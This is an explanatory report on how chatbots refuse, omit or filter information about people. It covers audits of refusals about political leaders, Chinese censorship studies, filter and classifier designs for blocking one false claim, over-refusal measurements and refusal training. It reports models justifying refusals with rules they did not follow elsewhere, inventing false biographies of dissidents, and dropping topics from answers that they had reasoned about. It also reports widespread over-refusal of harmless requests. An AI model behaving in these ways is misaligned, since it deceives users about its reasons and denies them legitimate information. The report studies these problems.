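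Some models justified refusals with rules they did not follow elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4 declined a request for a flyer about Erdogan, replying that it could not target specific world leaders and adding, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." It did not apply this rule to five flyers about Trump. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise bin Salman, replying that it could not produce protest material about heads of state, but then produced such material about others. As far as the Board could tell, these general rules did not exist. A user who asked only about Erdogan would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

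A more charitable explanation for some refusals is that the flyer could put the user at legal risk. The prompt describes a protest taking place in the country concerned, so the user might be there, and handing out a flyer against the king of Thailand can lead to prosecution. Models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation. But legal risk doesn't explain a claim that the same rule applies to every leader.

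A model could also refuse to write a flyer about Xi and still answer a factual question about accusations against him. The Board's figures therefore measure willingness to write criticism and are only indirect evidence about withheld information. When the prompts asked for a yes-or-no opinion on a leader or government, the refusal rate was 41% for both groups of countries.

The report appears to contain at least one mistake. According to its text, Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for critical material, but a table lists a 25% refusal rate for that model on Taiwan. An accidental swap of the table's rows for the Google and DeepSeek models would explain the discrepancy. The Board gets its money from a trust that Meta funded, and one of the tested models was Meta's, though the Board says Meta had no role in the research.

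The companies have said almost nothing about the findings. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that several of them did not immediately reply to the Associated Press. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ …* that a month later Meta declined to comment to Fortune, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

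The report says that it cannot determine the cause, but commentators have drawn firmer conclusions. Suzor, a Board member who helped to lead the study, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that the "clear implication" is that the models somehow reflect the speech restrictions of repressive countries. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) describes the problem as censorship. The pattern in the averages supports Suzor's reading, but the results for Erdogan and Lai show that this pattern is a poor predictor of what a particular model will do with a particular name.

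### Chinese models and dissidents

The Chinese government openly requires companies to restrict what their models produce. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) compared four Chinese models with five from the United States. They aimed to ask each model 145 questions about Chinese politics, including questions about dissidents, in 100 separate conversations per question. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was shorter than 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule agreed with human and machine judgments more than 90% of the time, but it misses long refusals and counts an honest "I do not know" as a refusal.

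In Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%. These rates cover all 145 questions, many of which concern events or policies.

DeepSeek's 36% is far higher than the 1.5% of Chinese-language requests that an earlier DeepSeek model refused in the audit of political figures. The two studies tested different models and asked different questions. Pan and Xu chose many topics because the Chinese government had censored them, whereas most of the 2,371 political figures have nothing to do with China. A refusal rate therefore means little without knowing which people or topics were tested.

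In some of the worst answers, the chatbot gave false information instead of refusing. Asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. In another answer, a model claimed that no official information in China identified the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Pan and Xu count such replies as "completely inaccurate", a category that made up about 22% of DeepSeek's answers and 6% to 10% of those from the American models they assessed. The audit of political figures would have discarded the answer about Liu as a hallucination. It is hard to tell from a single answer whether an invented biography results from censorship or missing knowledge, but in both cases the user doesn't get accurate information about the person.

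The authors considered whether Chinese models might differ because they are weaker or serve a different market. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between the two groups was much smaller, which counts against both explanations. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the government's rules took effect in August 2023, also refused least. But it was developed at a university, which might explain its low refusal rate equally well, and the authors say their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

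### Noticing what an answer leaves out

Users can see when a chatbot refuses to answer, but an omission gives them no sign that something is missing. Every biography leaves out most of a person's life, so an auditor needs a standard for what an answer should contain before counting a gap as an omission. The 80% rule provides one, but it fails whenever most models leave out the same fact.

DeepSeek-R1 displays its reasoning before it answers, so the reasoning can serve as another standard for detecting omissions. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, gave it 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored, mostly events and social issues rather than people. R1 returned an error or nothing for 12 of them. For another 72, the reasoning contained words from the topic but the final answer contained none. Counting only refusals would have missed these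 72 cases. The method depends on exact words, so an answer that described the topic in other terms could look like an omission.

Most users have no such access, but they can compare answers. Suppose someone suspects that a chatbot is withholding that the accountant Anna Berg testified at her employer's trial. They could ask about another witness whose testimony received as much newspaper coverage as hers. If the chatbot repeatedly mentions the other witness's testimony but not Berg's, brevity is a less likely explanation for the omission.

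Comparing a chatbot's responses about two people is more informative when the people are similar. Xi and Trump differ in many ways, including how much English text exists about each. Charles III and Vajiralongkorn are more alike, since both are kings, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote every flyer requested about Charles and none about Vajiralongkorn. Two candidates in the same election are even more alike. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how favourably the public viewed the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, and Claude 3 Haiku refused for Kamala Harris but not for Trump, though according to the paper, the prompt's wording may explain the difference.

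The auditor also has to keep the apparent user the same. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models descriptions of simulated users before asking about political topics, and found that Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate varied by 17 percentage points with the user's race and by 13 with their ideology. Two people who ask a chatbot the same question may therefore get different answers because of what it has been told about them.

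Asking about the same person in a second language changes the text the model is likely to draw on. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, put the same questions about Chinese leaders and institutions to commercial models in Chinese and English. Nine annotators, comparing the answers blind, judged the Chinese one more favourable 75.3% of the time. This measures tone, and a favourable answer may still include the accusation, but an auditor can use the result to decide where to look for missing facts.

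### What an outside audit cannot settle

Chance is the easiest explanation to test when an audit finds a gap. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a question once and answer it the next time. Suppose a model receives five requests about each of two leaders and refuses five of the ten, and the name makes no difference. All five refusals would fall on the same leader less than once in a hundred trials, but a split of four to one or wider would occur about once in five. Claude's results for Trump and Xi are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, while its two refusals for Ishiba against one for Boric could easily be. The audit of 2,371 figures has only one answer for each combination of model, language and person, so it can support an average for people born in Russia but not a claim about any one of them.

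Missing knowledge is harder to rule out as a cause. Some of the refusals in that audit were statements that the model had no information about the person, which is the correct answer if it has none. An auditor can ask easier questions about the same person, but a model that has learned to withhold information about someone may give the same response to those. Noels and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish missing knowledge from the effects of safety filters or the behaviour of the API.

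The form of a refusal gives a clue to its source. The same researchers assume that errors and canned messages come from a separate filter, and that more varied refusals come from the model's training. That is plausible, although training can also teach a model to repeat a stock sentence. Pan and Xu found that refusal rates differed much less between Chinese and English prompts than between Chinese and American models. This suggests that Chinese-language training text doesn't fully explain the refusals, but it doesn't show whether the companies used filters, refusal training or both.

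Ordinary training text can slant a chatbot's answers without any filter. Waight and colleagues further trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on news articles scripted by the Chinese state. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. This experiment was possible only because Meta had released the model's weights. For closed commercial models, the researchers had to rely on indirect evidence, and they say that none of their studies is decisive on its own.

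Access to a model's internals might narrow the possibilities further. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) proposes giving a model pairs of prompts that differ only in the person or group they name, finding the internal signals that accompany a refusal, and changing those signals to see whether the refusals change. The paper demonstrates the approach on harmful requests. It leaves to future work a test of whether the audit can detect bias in a model deliberately trained to refuse more often for one group.

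## How precisely can a filter or a standing instruction block one claim?

Suppose the operator adds an output filter to the chatbot that calls the accountant Anna Berg a convicted fraudster. The chatbot then writes five answers for different users:

- The claim: "A court convicted Anna Berg of fraud."
- A denial: "No court ever convicted Anna Berg of fraud."
- Her testimony: "Anna Berg gave evidence at her former employer's fraud trial."
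- A namesake: "A court convicted the broker Anna Berg of fraud."
- A news report: "A newspaper found that a chatbot had falsely called Anna Berg a convicted fraudster."

The filter should stop the first answer and let the other four through. Whether it can do so depends on how much of an answer's meaning it takes into account.

### From a name search to a language model

The crudest filter searches the answer for "Anna Berg" and blocks all five, much as ChatGPT did with "David Mayer".

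A slightly finer filter blocks text only if it contains a topic word as well as the name. If the operator lists "convicted", "guilty" and "prison", the testimony gets through, but the denial, the broker example and the news report stay blocked because they all contain "convicted". "Anna Berg served time" also gets through, because it contains none of the listed words. The operator could add "fraud" to catch "Anna Berg took part in the fraud", but the filter would then block the testimony again. Adding words to the list usually reduces under-blocking but increases over-blocking.

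The operator can also have a program work out which person an answer refers to, a task known as entity linking. The program compares the text around the name with a short description of the accountant, such as her profession and former employer. It can then allow answers about the broker, and it may recognise "the accountant who gave evidence" even without a name. If an answer gives only the name, the program also has to read the user's question. Entity linking does not help with the denial or the news report, because both are about the accountant and the topic of the claim.

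To build a trained classifier, the operator would collect many sentences about Berg, label each one according to whether it asserts the conviction, and train a model on them to score new answers between 0 and 1. The filter blocks every answer that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more insinuations but also more denials. If the training examples include few denials, the classifier will probably learn to flag any answer in which Berg's name appears near "convicted", as a simple word search would.

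The most precise design uses a second language model to check whether an answer asserts that a court convicted the accountant Anna Berg of fraud. Google's filter model ShieldGemma works roughly like this. It reads a text together with a written policy and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its next token (Chance and Chang, 2026, *Policy Over Purpose*). To block a different claim, the operator only has to edit the policy. But before judging a text, the model must work out which clauses of a possibly long policy apply, which takes extra computation (*LPG*, 2026).

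The table shows what each design should do with the five answers. The first three designs follow fixed rules, so their results are predictable if the linking works. The last two columns are expectations.

| Answer | Name | Name and topic words | Right person and topic words | Trained classifier | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | blocks | blocks | blocks | blocks | blocks |
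| A denial | blocks | blocks | blocks | may block | passes, with some errors |
| Her testimony | blocks | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| A namesake | blocks | blocks | passes | may block | passes if the context identifies her |
| A news report | blocks | blocks | blocks | may block | passes, with some errors |

### Why denials and quotations are hard

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them, and this distinction separates a claim from a denial in nearly the same words. Someone who writes "A court convicted Anna Berg" uses the words to accuse her, while someone who writes "The rumour that a court convicted Anna Berg is false" only mentions the accusation. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, examined 1,826 pairs of harmful statements and opposing replies. On average, the longest run of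 text a reply shared with the original statement was 3.44 words.

The researchers then tested whether several systems would flag corrections of false claims, many about COVID-19 vaccines, as misinformation. GPT-4 flagged 10.21% of the corrections and GPT-3.5 flagged 22.11%. A small classifier trained to detect fake news flagged 97.93%. It also flagged about 95% of the real misinformation, so it was flagging almost everything on the subject.

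GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of the corrections with quotation marks and 9.84% of those without, although the set probably included few with quotation marks. Gligorić and colleagues had expected the higher rate, because people tend to quote the most severe language word for word. The systems made fewer mistakes when a reply used blunt words such as "fake" or "lying". A calm sentence such as "Berg appeared at the trial only as a witness" may therefore be more likely to be wrongly flagged than an angry one, even though it is the better correction.

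GPT-4 made fewer of these errors when the researchers gave it a definition of use and mention, several worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. It then flagged 4.18% of the corrections instead of 10.21%, and the share of real misinformation it caught fell only from 91.98% to 89.57%. These results are from 2024, and the model is now old. The task was also broader than the one about Berg, since GPT-4 had to detect misinformation of any kind. A filter that checks for one exact claim has a narrower task and might make fewer mistakes.

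Attribution is harder, because a filter that treated every attributed claim as harmless would let through "According to a blog, a court convicted Anna Berg of fraud". The news report in the table has almost the same structure but is harmless because it includes the word "falsely". In a longer answer, the correction might come three paragraphs after the claim, so the filter has to check the whole text.

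### Checking an answer while it is being written

Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it, so a filter that checks only finished answers may act after the user has read the claim. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic deals with this in its filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An "exchange classifier" assesses the user's prompt, then checks each batch of tokens in the answer as the model produces it, along with the conversation so far.

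If the filter reads the question as well as the answer, it can catch a bare "Yes" to a question about Berg's conviction, which it could not interpret from the answer alone. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) had the same problem with multiple-choice questions in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*. The model answered with a single letter, which an output filter could not evaluate, so they filtered the questions instead.

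A filter that checks unfinished text has to classify it before its meaning is settled. "A court convicted Anna Berg" may become "A court convicted Anna Berg of fraud" or "A court convicted Anna Berg's employer". Cunningham and colleagues addressed a related problem when they trained a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal signals at each token. They averaged its scores over a sliding window so that one misleading token could not cause a whole answer to be flagged. They also changed the training so that the probe could confidently rate an opening as harmless even if the answer later became harmful.

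An answer about Berg can also change in the opposite direction, from accusation to correction. In "A court convicted Anna Berg of fraud, according to a rumour that turned out to be false", the first seven words read as an accusation. Averaging the filter's scores over a short window would not help much, because all seven words are part of the accusation. The operator could hold back each sentence or paragraph until the filter has checked it, but the user would have to wait longer.

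Cunningham and colleagues also reduced the compute needed for filtering by using two stages. In one version, a classifier that used little compute screened every conversation and passed about 10% of them to a more accurate classifier for the decision. An operator could similarly block the claim about Berg by searching for her name first, then using a language model to check the answers that contain it. Very few answers mention her, so the language model would rarely run, and it would judge the denial and the news report by their content. An accusation that the name search missed would never reach the language model.

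### An early test on invented authors

Thaker and colleagues ran one of the first direct comparisons of name searches, trained classifiers and language models as filters. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors. No real document mentions these authors, so a model knows about them only if someone trains it on the set. The researchers took a version of the open model Llama 2 7B that had learned all the answers and tried to stop it from revealing anything about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

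Each filter checked the model's answer and either withheld it or let it through. The two language-model filters used a one-line prompt asking whether the text contained information about any of the target authors. The researchers measured how many questions about the target authors the system declined to answer, and how many about the other authors it still answered correctly.

| Filter | Target questions blocked (2 / 10 / 20 authors) | Other questions answered correctly (2 / 10 / 20 authors) |
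|---|---|---|
| Name search | 100% / 94% / 92% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| GPT-4 | 95% / 97.5% / 92.2% | 99.8% / 99.6% / 99.5% |
| Llama 2 7B with a classifier trained on TOFU | 97% / 99% / 97% | 99% / 99% / 93% |
| Llama 2 7B without extra training | 82.5% / 99.5% / 92.5% | 75.3% / 9.9% / 21.2% |

Without extra training, Llama 2 blocked nearly all the questions about ten invented target authors, but it also blocked most of the questions about everyone else. Training a small classifier on top of the same model largely fixed this overblocking. GPT-4 did well without extra training, perhaps partly because it had generated the invented authors.

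The name search had the best overall results, which Thaker and colleagues took as a warning about the benchmark, TOFU. Nearly every question in it contains the name of exactly one author, so matching names is enough to separate the target questions from the rest. TOFU has no questions about denials of a claim or about different people who share a name.

The questions that the filters were supposed to let through were all about other authors. A filter could therefore score 100% while suppressing every fact about the target authors, including their birthplaces and the titles of their books, which is what the researchers had asked the filters to do. TOFU measures entity-level blocking, so the 99% figures for GPT-4 do not show whether the same model would let through Berg's testimony while blocking the claim that a court convicted her.

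### What a standing instruction does

An instruction in the prompt takes even less effort than a filter. Thaker and colleagues told models to answer as if they had never known about the Harry Potter books, and not to reveal that they had unlearned anything. Across 300 questions, the instruction roughly halved Llama 2 7B's score for familiarity with the books. GPT-4, a much stronger model, scored lower than every Llama 2 model in the test, often because it refused to answer.

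A similar instruction did not change Llama 2's answers about the invented authors. The model had learned those answers almost word for word, and the paper does not explain why the instruction failed.

The Harry Potter instruction also affected questions unrelated to the books. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 57.7% to 18.9%. On an easy science test it fell from 74.4% to 63.9%, and on two other tests it barely changed. Thaker and colleagues suggest that such models may be very sensitive to a question's phrasing. An irrelevant sentence in the prompt would probably affect a current model much less. But a permanent instruction about Anna Berg would be present in millions of conversations unrelated to her, so the operator should check how it affects them.

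Adding the instruction only when it is relevant can limit this side effect. In another experiment, on questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking, Thaker and colleagues used Llama 2 to screen each question and, if it looked dangerous, added an instruction to answer wrongly. The main model's accuracy on a broad general-knowledge test was 58.1% without any block, 56.6% with this one and 46.1% with a permanent instruction. The two methods suppressed the dangerous answers to a similar degree, but their instructions were worded differently, so the comparison is not exact. An operator could likewise add an instruction about Berg only when her name comes up. That instruction should not ask for wrong answers, because they might add a second false claim about her.

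In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied what happens inside a model given such an instruction. They told Llama 2 to complete a factual sentence truthfully with a single word, but forbade it from using a particular word. For the sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", they forbade either "California" or an irrelevant word such as "Florida". On average, forbidding the right answer reduced its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with forbidding a wrong one.

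The model often gave a false answer instead, partly because the experiment allowed only one-word answers, which left it little room to explain that it couldn't say. But a badly worded instruction about a person could have the same effect. A model told not to use the word "convicted" could replace it with "acquitted", which is also false about Berg because she never stood trial.

The suppression could also spread to a word that was not forbidden. When Wang and colleagues forbade the irrelevant word "floor", Llama 2 correctly answered "California" 96.3% of the time. When the same instruction also described the model as an assistant "from California", the probability of the right answer fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the most likely reply.

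The researchers traced this to attention heads, parts of the model that carry information from one word to another. Some of the heads that normally suppress the forbidden word also reacted to "California" when it only appeared in the instruction. About 35 of the model's 1,057 components were enough to produce the usual suppression, and many of them followed rough rules of thumb. If the same thing happened with an instruction about Berg, words such as "accountant" and "fraud" might become less likely in true answers too. One example from 2023 isn't enough to conclude that current models do this, but it is easy to test for.

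How much an instruction blocks also depends on its wording. A model told "Do not state that a court convicted the accountant Anna Berg" can still say that no court convicted her. The instruction telling Grok to ignore every source that mentioned a claim also excluded sources that denied it.

### Filters that follow a written policy

By 2025, developers had begun to offer models built to apply a policy that the operator writes. How well they work depends heavily on the policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that looks for confidential information in prompts to coding assistants. In a test of 927 prompts, the filter with a detailed plain-language policy caught 96.5% of the prompts it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 3.0% of the rest. With a one-line policy, the same model caught only 60.1% and wrongly stopped 1.6%. With instructions as long as the detailed policy but filled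 with irrelevant text, it caught 59.2% and wrongly stopped 13.8%, so the improvement came from the policy's content, not its length.

This suggests that the operator in Berg's case should write more than one sentence. A useful policy would describe the accountant, distinguish her from the broker, and include examples of denials and news reports that the filter should let through.

Chance and Chang's results give a reason to doubt that a filter or a standing instruction can block one claim precisely. They tested four moderation systems and four general models on 300 social media posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. The same word can be an insult or an expression of solidarity, depending on who uses it and how. Only the systems whose policy was part of the prompt responded to changes in the policy, and even in those systems, explicit definitions changed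 the models' explanations more than their decisions.

The two results are compatible if the tasks differ in difficulty. Someone can describe confidential data fairly completely in writing, but whether a slur is an insult often depends on facts about the speaker that the post does not contain. Blocking a claim about Anna Berg is closer to the easier, confidential-data task when the sentence contains the denial, as in "No court ever convicted Anna Berg", and closer to the slur task when it is unclear which of two Anna Bergs is meant.

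A filter that has to block many claims at once can often get at least one wrong. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports on two open models that apply written policies. When OpenAI gave the larger model several policies together, it classified 46.3% of the texts correctly under all of them. GPT-5, at a "thinking" setting, managed 43.2%. Because one mistake under any policy counts as a failure, accuracy on each policy could be much higher. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about the same. The result is therefore weak evidence about a filter with a single claim to check, but it is a reason not to put a thousand people's claims into one prompt.

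OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform these models, and that running the models on everything is slow and expensive. Nobody has tens of thousands of real examples of a claim about one accountant, although a language model could generate artificial ones.

A log of sensible explanations doesn't prove that a filter is precise. *ConsisGuard* (2026) cites research showing that a model's stated reasons can be only weakly connected to its verdict. A filter might correctly explain that a sentence is a denial and still block it.

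### How often deployed classifiers block harmless text

The lowest published rates of refusing harmless requests come from Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with weapons of mass destruction. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The newer two-stage system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, or about one in 2,000, over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

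Most of those requests had nothing to do with weapons, and the rate of wrong flags is much higher for subjects close to the target. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version wrongly flagged 1.50% of the questions in a general chemistry test but 26.05% in an expert one. At the same level of protection, larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes. The researchers think the smaller ones did not understand the chemistry well enough.

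Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, shows the same contrast on a larger scale. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of sessions involved no intervention by the classifiers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Vals AI counted refusals as wrong answers, the model's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so the classifiers must have stopped more than a third of the questions.

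This was largely deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. The blocks covered a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless, because Anthropic considered missing a dangerous request far worse than blocking a harmless one. In August it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow, used them to produce new training examples and retrained the classifier. Biology-related blocks fell by about 85% in its tests. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider margin in cybersecurity and acknowledged that the classifiers would still block some harmless uses.

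Other filters vary widely in how often they flag harmless text. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that, in one group of harmless legal examples, Meta's Llama Guard 2 flagged every one, while ShieldGemma and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety flagged none. Flagging none doesn't necessarily mean a filter is accurate, since a filter that never blocks anything would get the same result.

A filter can also have high overall accuracy while wrongly flagging much of the safe content. The filter in *Jev-Guard* (2026) correctly classified 85.20% of the examples in a content-safety test but wrongly flagged 54.31% of the safe ones. Its overall accuracy was still high because roughly three in four examples were unsafe, and it missed only 1.76% of those.

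### Why claims about people are different

None of these rates predicts how a filter on the claim about Anna Berg would perform. The easiest mistake is to measure false positives as a share of all traffic, which hides the loss of true answers about her. If one answer in a million mentions her, a name search that blocked every such answer, including every correction, would have a false-positive rate of at most 0.0001%, or 1/500 of Anthropic's 0.05%. The loss shows up only in the share of true answers about Berg that the filter blocks. Precision also depends on how rare the claim is.

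Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous even if the writer quotes them, attributes them to a blog or adds that nobody should follow them. A classifier for dangerous chemistry can therefore treat use and mention alike and still be right most of the time. A filter that did the same with the claim about Berg would also block the denial and the news report. It would also have to distinguish Berg from other people with the same name, a problem that doesn't arise with chemicals.

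In other respects a claim about a person may be easier to block. Anthropic's classifiers have to cover a whole field of knowledge, and deciding whether an unfamiliar laboratory method is dangerous may require an expert. Any careful reader can usually tell whether a sentence says Berg was convicted. A wide safety margin is also harder to justify, because one missed falsehood about an accountant may harm her badly, but the harm is not comparable to that of a biological weapon.

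The effect of a false alarm also depends on what replaces the blocked answer. When Fable 5's biology classifier intervenes, the system passes the request to a less capable model. That would help Berg little, because another model might invent the same conviction. Since the claim about her is false, the operator could instead replace every blocked answer with a fixed sentence, such as "No court has convicted the accountant Anna Berg of fraud; she was a witness." If the filter blocked a denial by mistake, the user would still read a denial. But a user who had asked about the broker would get a true sentence about the wrong woman. This remedy works only for false claims, not for a private fact such as Berg's depression.

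## Can refusal training single out one person or one fact?

Unlike an output filter, refusal training changes the model itself, so a refusal about Anna Berg would also occur in other companies' chatbots built on the same model. But the developer cannot specify exactly what the model will refuse, as a filter's policy can. What the training examples have in common determines which other questions the model refuses.

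### Why refusals spread to harmless questions

In the simplest form of refusal training, the developer trains the model on a mix of ordinary requests paired with helpful answers and forbidden requests paired with polite refusals. Training raises the probability of each token in the desired reply. A small share of refusals can have a large effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples and the trained model responded safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

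Most of those prompts were not in the training data, so the model had to generalise, and it can do so from any feature that separates the refused examples from the rest. If the word "kill" appears in many refused prompts and few ordinary ones, it predicts a refusal about as well as the user's intent does. The model may then refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a running program. Refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a forbidden one, is called over-refusal.

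Lu and colleagues repeated this kind of training on three small open models, using 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models then resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, but refusals of harmless lookalikes rose above 20%. The researchers explain this with a simple relation. When a model trains on a refusal to prompt x, the probability that it gives the same refusal to another prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to the similarity K of the two prompts:

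change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K compares the weight changes produced by training on each of two prompts. If these changes point in the same direction, a training step on one prompt also changes the model's reply to the other. The researchers estimated K only for the first token of the reply, because earlier research had found that this token largely determines whether the model refuses. K between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes was high throughout training. The models learned to refuse but did not learn to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

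Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse fifty differently worded questions about whether a court convicted Anna Berg of fraud, and to answer thousands of ordinary requests. Her name appears in all fifty questions and nowhere else, so the model can fit the training data by refusing every request that mentions her, which is broader than the developer intended. If the ordinary requests include no questions about fraud convictions, the model can also fit the data by refusing all such questions, whoever they are about.

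### How often models over-refuse

Two sets of test prompts made over-refusal measurable. XSTest, from 2023, contains 250 harmless prompts written by hand to look unsafe. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) reports that XSTest identified overreliance on particular words as a main cause of false refusals. OR-Bench then used automatic rewriting to produce 80,000 harmless prompts that look unsafe, in ten categories.

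In a later paper, *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) assembled 340 harmless and 240 harmful prompts and marked the words in each that might set off a refusal. They judged the replies by hand, counting partial refusals as well as full ones. DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% of the harmless prompts and Llama 3.3 refused 5.4%. The rate for Qwen2-VL, a model that also processes images, is 27.4% in the paper's table but 57.2% in its text. The table's rates for individual kinds of prompt fit the lower figure. Qwen2-VL fully refused 40% of the prompts that used violent words about harmless targets, such as how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights.

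In the two categories that concern people, the models rarely refused questions about public information on real people, such as Lionel Messi's statistics at the 2022 World Cup, but often refused questions about private details of fictional people. Asked for things like Harry Potter's social security number, DeepSeek-Coder refused fully or partly 80% of the time and Qwen2-VL 52%. The scoring inflates these figures somewhat, because it counted a reply that the model did not know the number as a partial refusal. But 64% of DeepSeek-Coder's replies were full refusals, although nobody's privacy was at stake. A phrase such as "social security number" apparently influenced refusals more than whose number it was.

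How users describe themselves can also trigger refusals. Kucherenko and colleagues gave four small open models 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, with and without an opening such as "I am a defense lawyer". Claims of legal authority significantly increased refusals in three of the models. They then asked the models to extract the key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. Llama 3.1 8B refused 18.8% of the English versions without the opening and 69.0% when the user claimed to work for a national supreme court. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost none. A lawyer researching the trial of Berg's employer could therefore be refused true information even if nobody had trained the model to refuse anything about Berg.

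The effect also varied by language. The supreme-court opening raised the refusal rate of Apertus, a Swiss open model, from 1.1% to 19.3% on French court texts, but only from 0.8% to 2.5% on German ones. If a developer trained and tested a refusal about Berg in English, it might also be broader in French and weaker in German.

Large commercial models do much better on tests of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives results on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them through the API and 0.34% in the claude.ai chatbot, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% and 1.54%. With the same weights, the system prompt also raised Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses to harmful requests from 94.67% to 99.53%.

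This progress is uneven. In Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity-related coding requests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also wrongly refused acceptable ones more often.

These rates are for the models without the separate classifiers that Anthropic adds in its products. Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, refused 0.01% of the harmless requests through the API. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Fable 5's classifiers were on, the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. As with filters, a refusal that affects a single name would also be hard to see in an average over 16 policy areas.

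### Training on pairs that differ in one respect

The most direct remedy for over-refusal is to also train the model on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with normal answers. If the training data includes a helpful answer to "How do I kill a Python process?", the word "kill" becomes a less reliable sign that the model should refuse.

Lu and colleagues go further by adding a training stage before ordinary refusal training. Using 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble them, they adjust the signals halfway through the model to be similar for prompts of the same kind and different otherwise. This stage gives the most weight to the hardest pairs and leaves the later layers fixed. After refusal training, the model should refuse fewer harmless prompts because their signals are now less similar to those of harmful ones.

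The paper reports that this reduced over-refusal while largely preserving safety and general ability. But the 250 lookalikes came from XSTest, one of the five tests of over-refusal, so the results on the other four are better evidence of how the models respond to harmless prompts that are new to them.

An operator can also tell the model to ignore a trigger word, without changing the model's weights. Yuan and colleagues found that this and similar remedies made models answer more harmless prompts, but could weaken their protection against harmful ones. The remedy makes little sense for Berg, because the trigger word would be her name, and a model that ignores it cannot tell whom the question is about.

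### An experiment on real people

*Learning to Refuse* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed experiment on refusals about named people. The researchers imagined that some people had asked for all their personal information to be protected, and tried to teach a model to refuse questions about them while still answering questions about everyone else. They call this unlearning, but the model learns to refuse, and the paper does not show that the facts were removed from its weights.

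The researchers collected names from an existing set of trivia questions, took the opening of each person's Wikipedia article, and had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers per person. After checks, 2,492 people remained. They then tested what Llama 3 8B, a small open model, already knew about these people. A second model marked each reply correct unless it contradicted the reference answer, so vague replies could pass. The experiment used only the 466 people for whom Llama answered at least 80% of the questions correctly. Their Wikipedia pages averaged nearly twice as many monthly views as the others'.

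The forget set covered one tenth of the 466 people, or about 47, and the model was supposed to stop answering questions about them. The retain set covered everyone else, and the model was supposed to keep answering questions about them correctly. For each person, the researchers trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half, so a refusal learned from a question about someone's birthplace had to carry over to a question about their awards.

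#### Refusals with a name in them

Earlier methods trained models to reply "I don't know" to questions about the target people. Liu and colleagues suspected that this reply, which is the same for everyone, did little to teach the model whom to protect. They replaced it with 100 differently worded refusals that include the person's name, such as "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about [name]."

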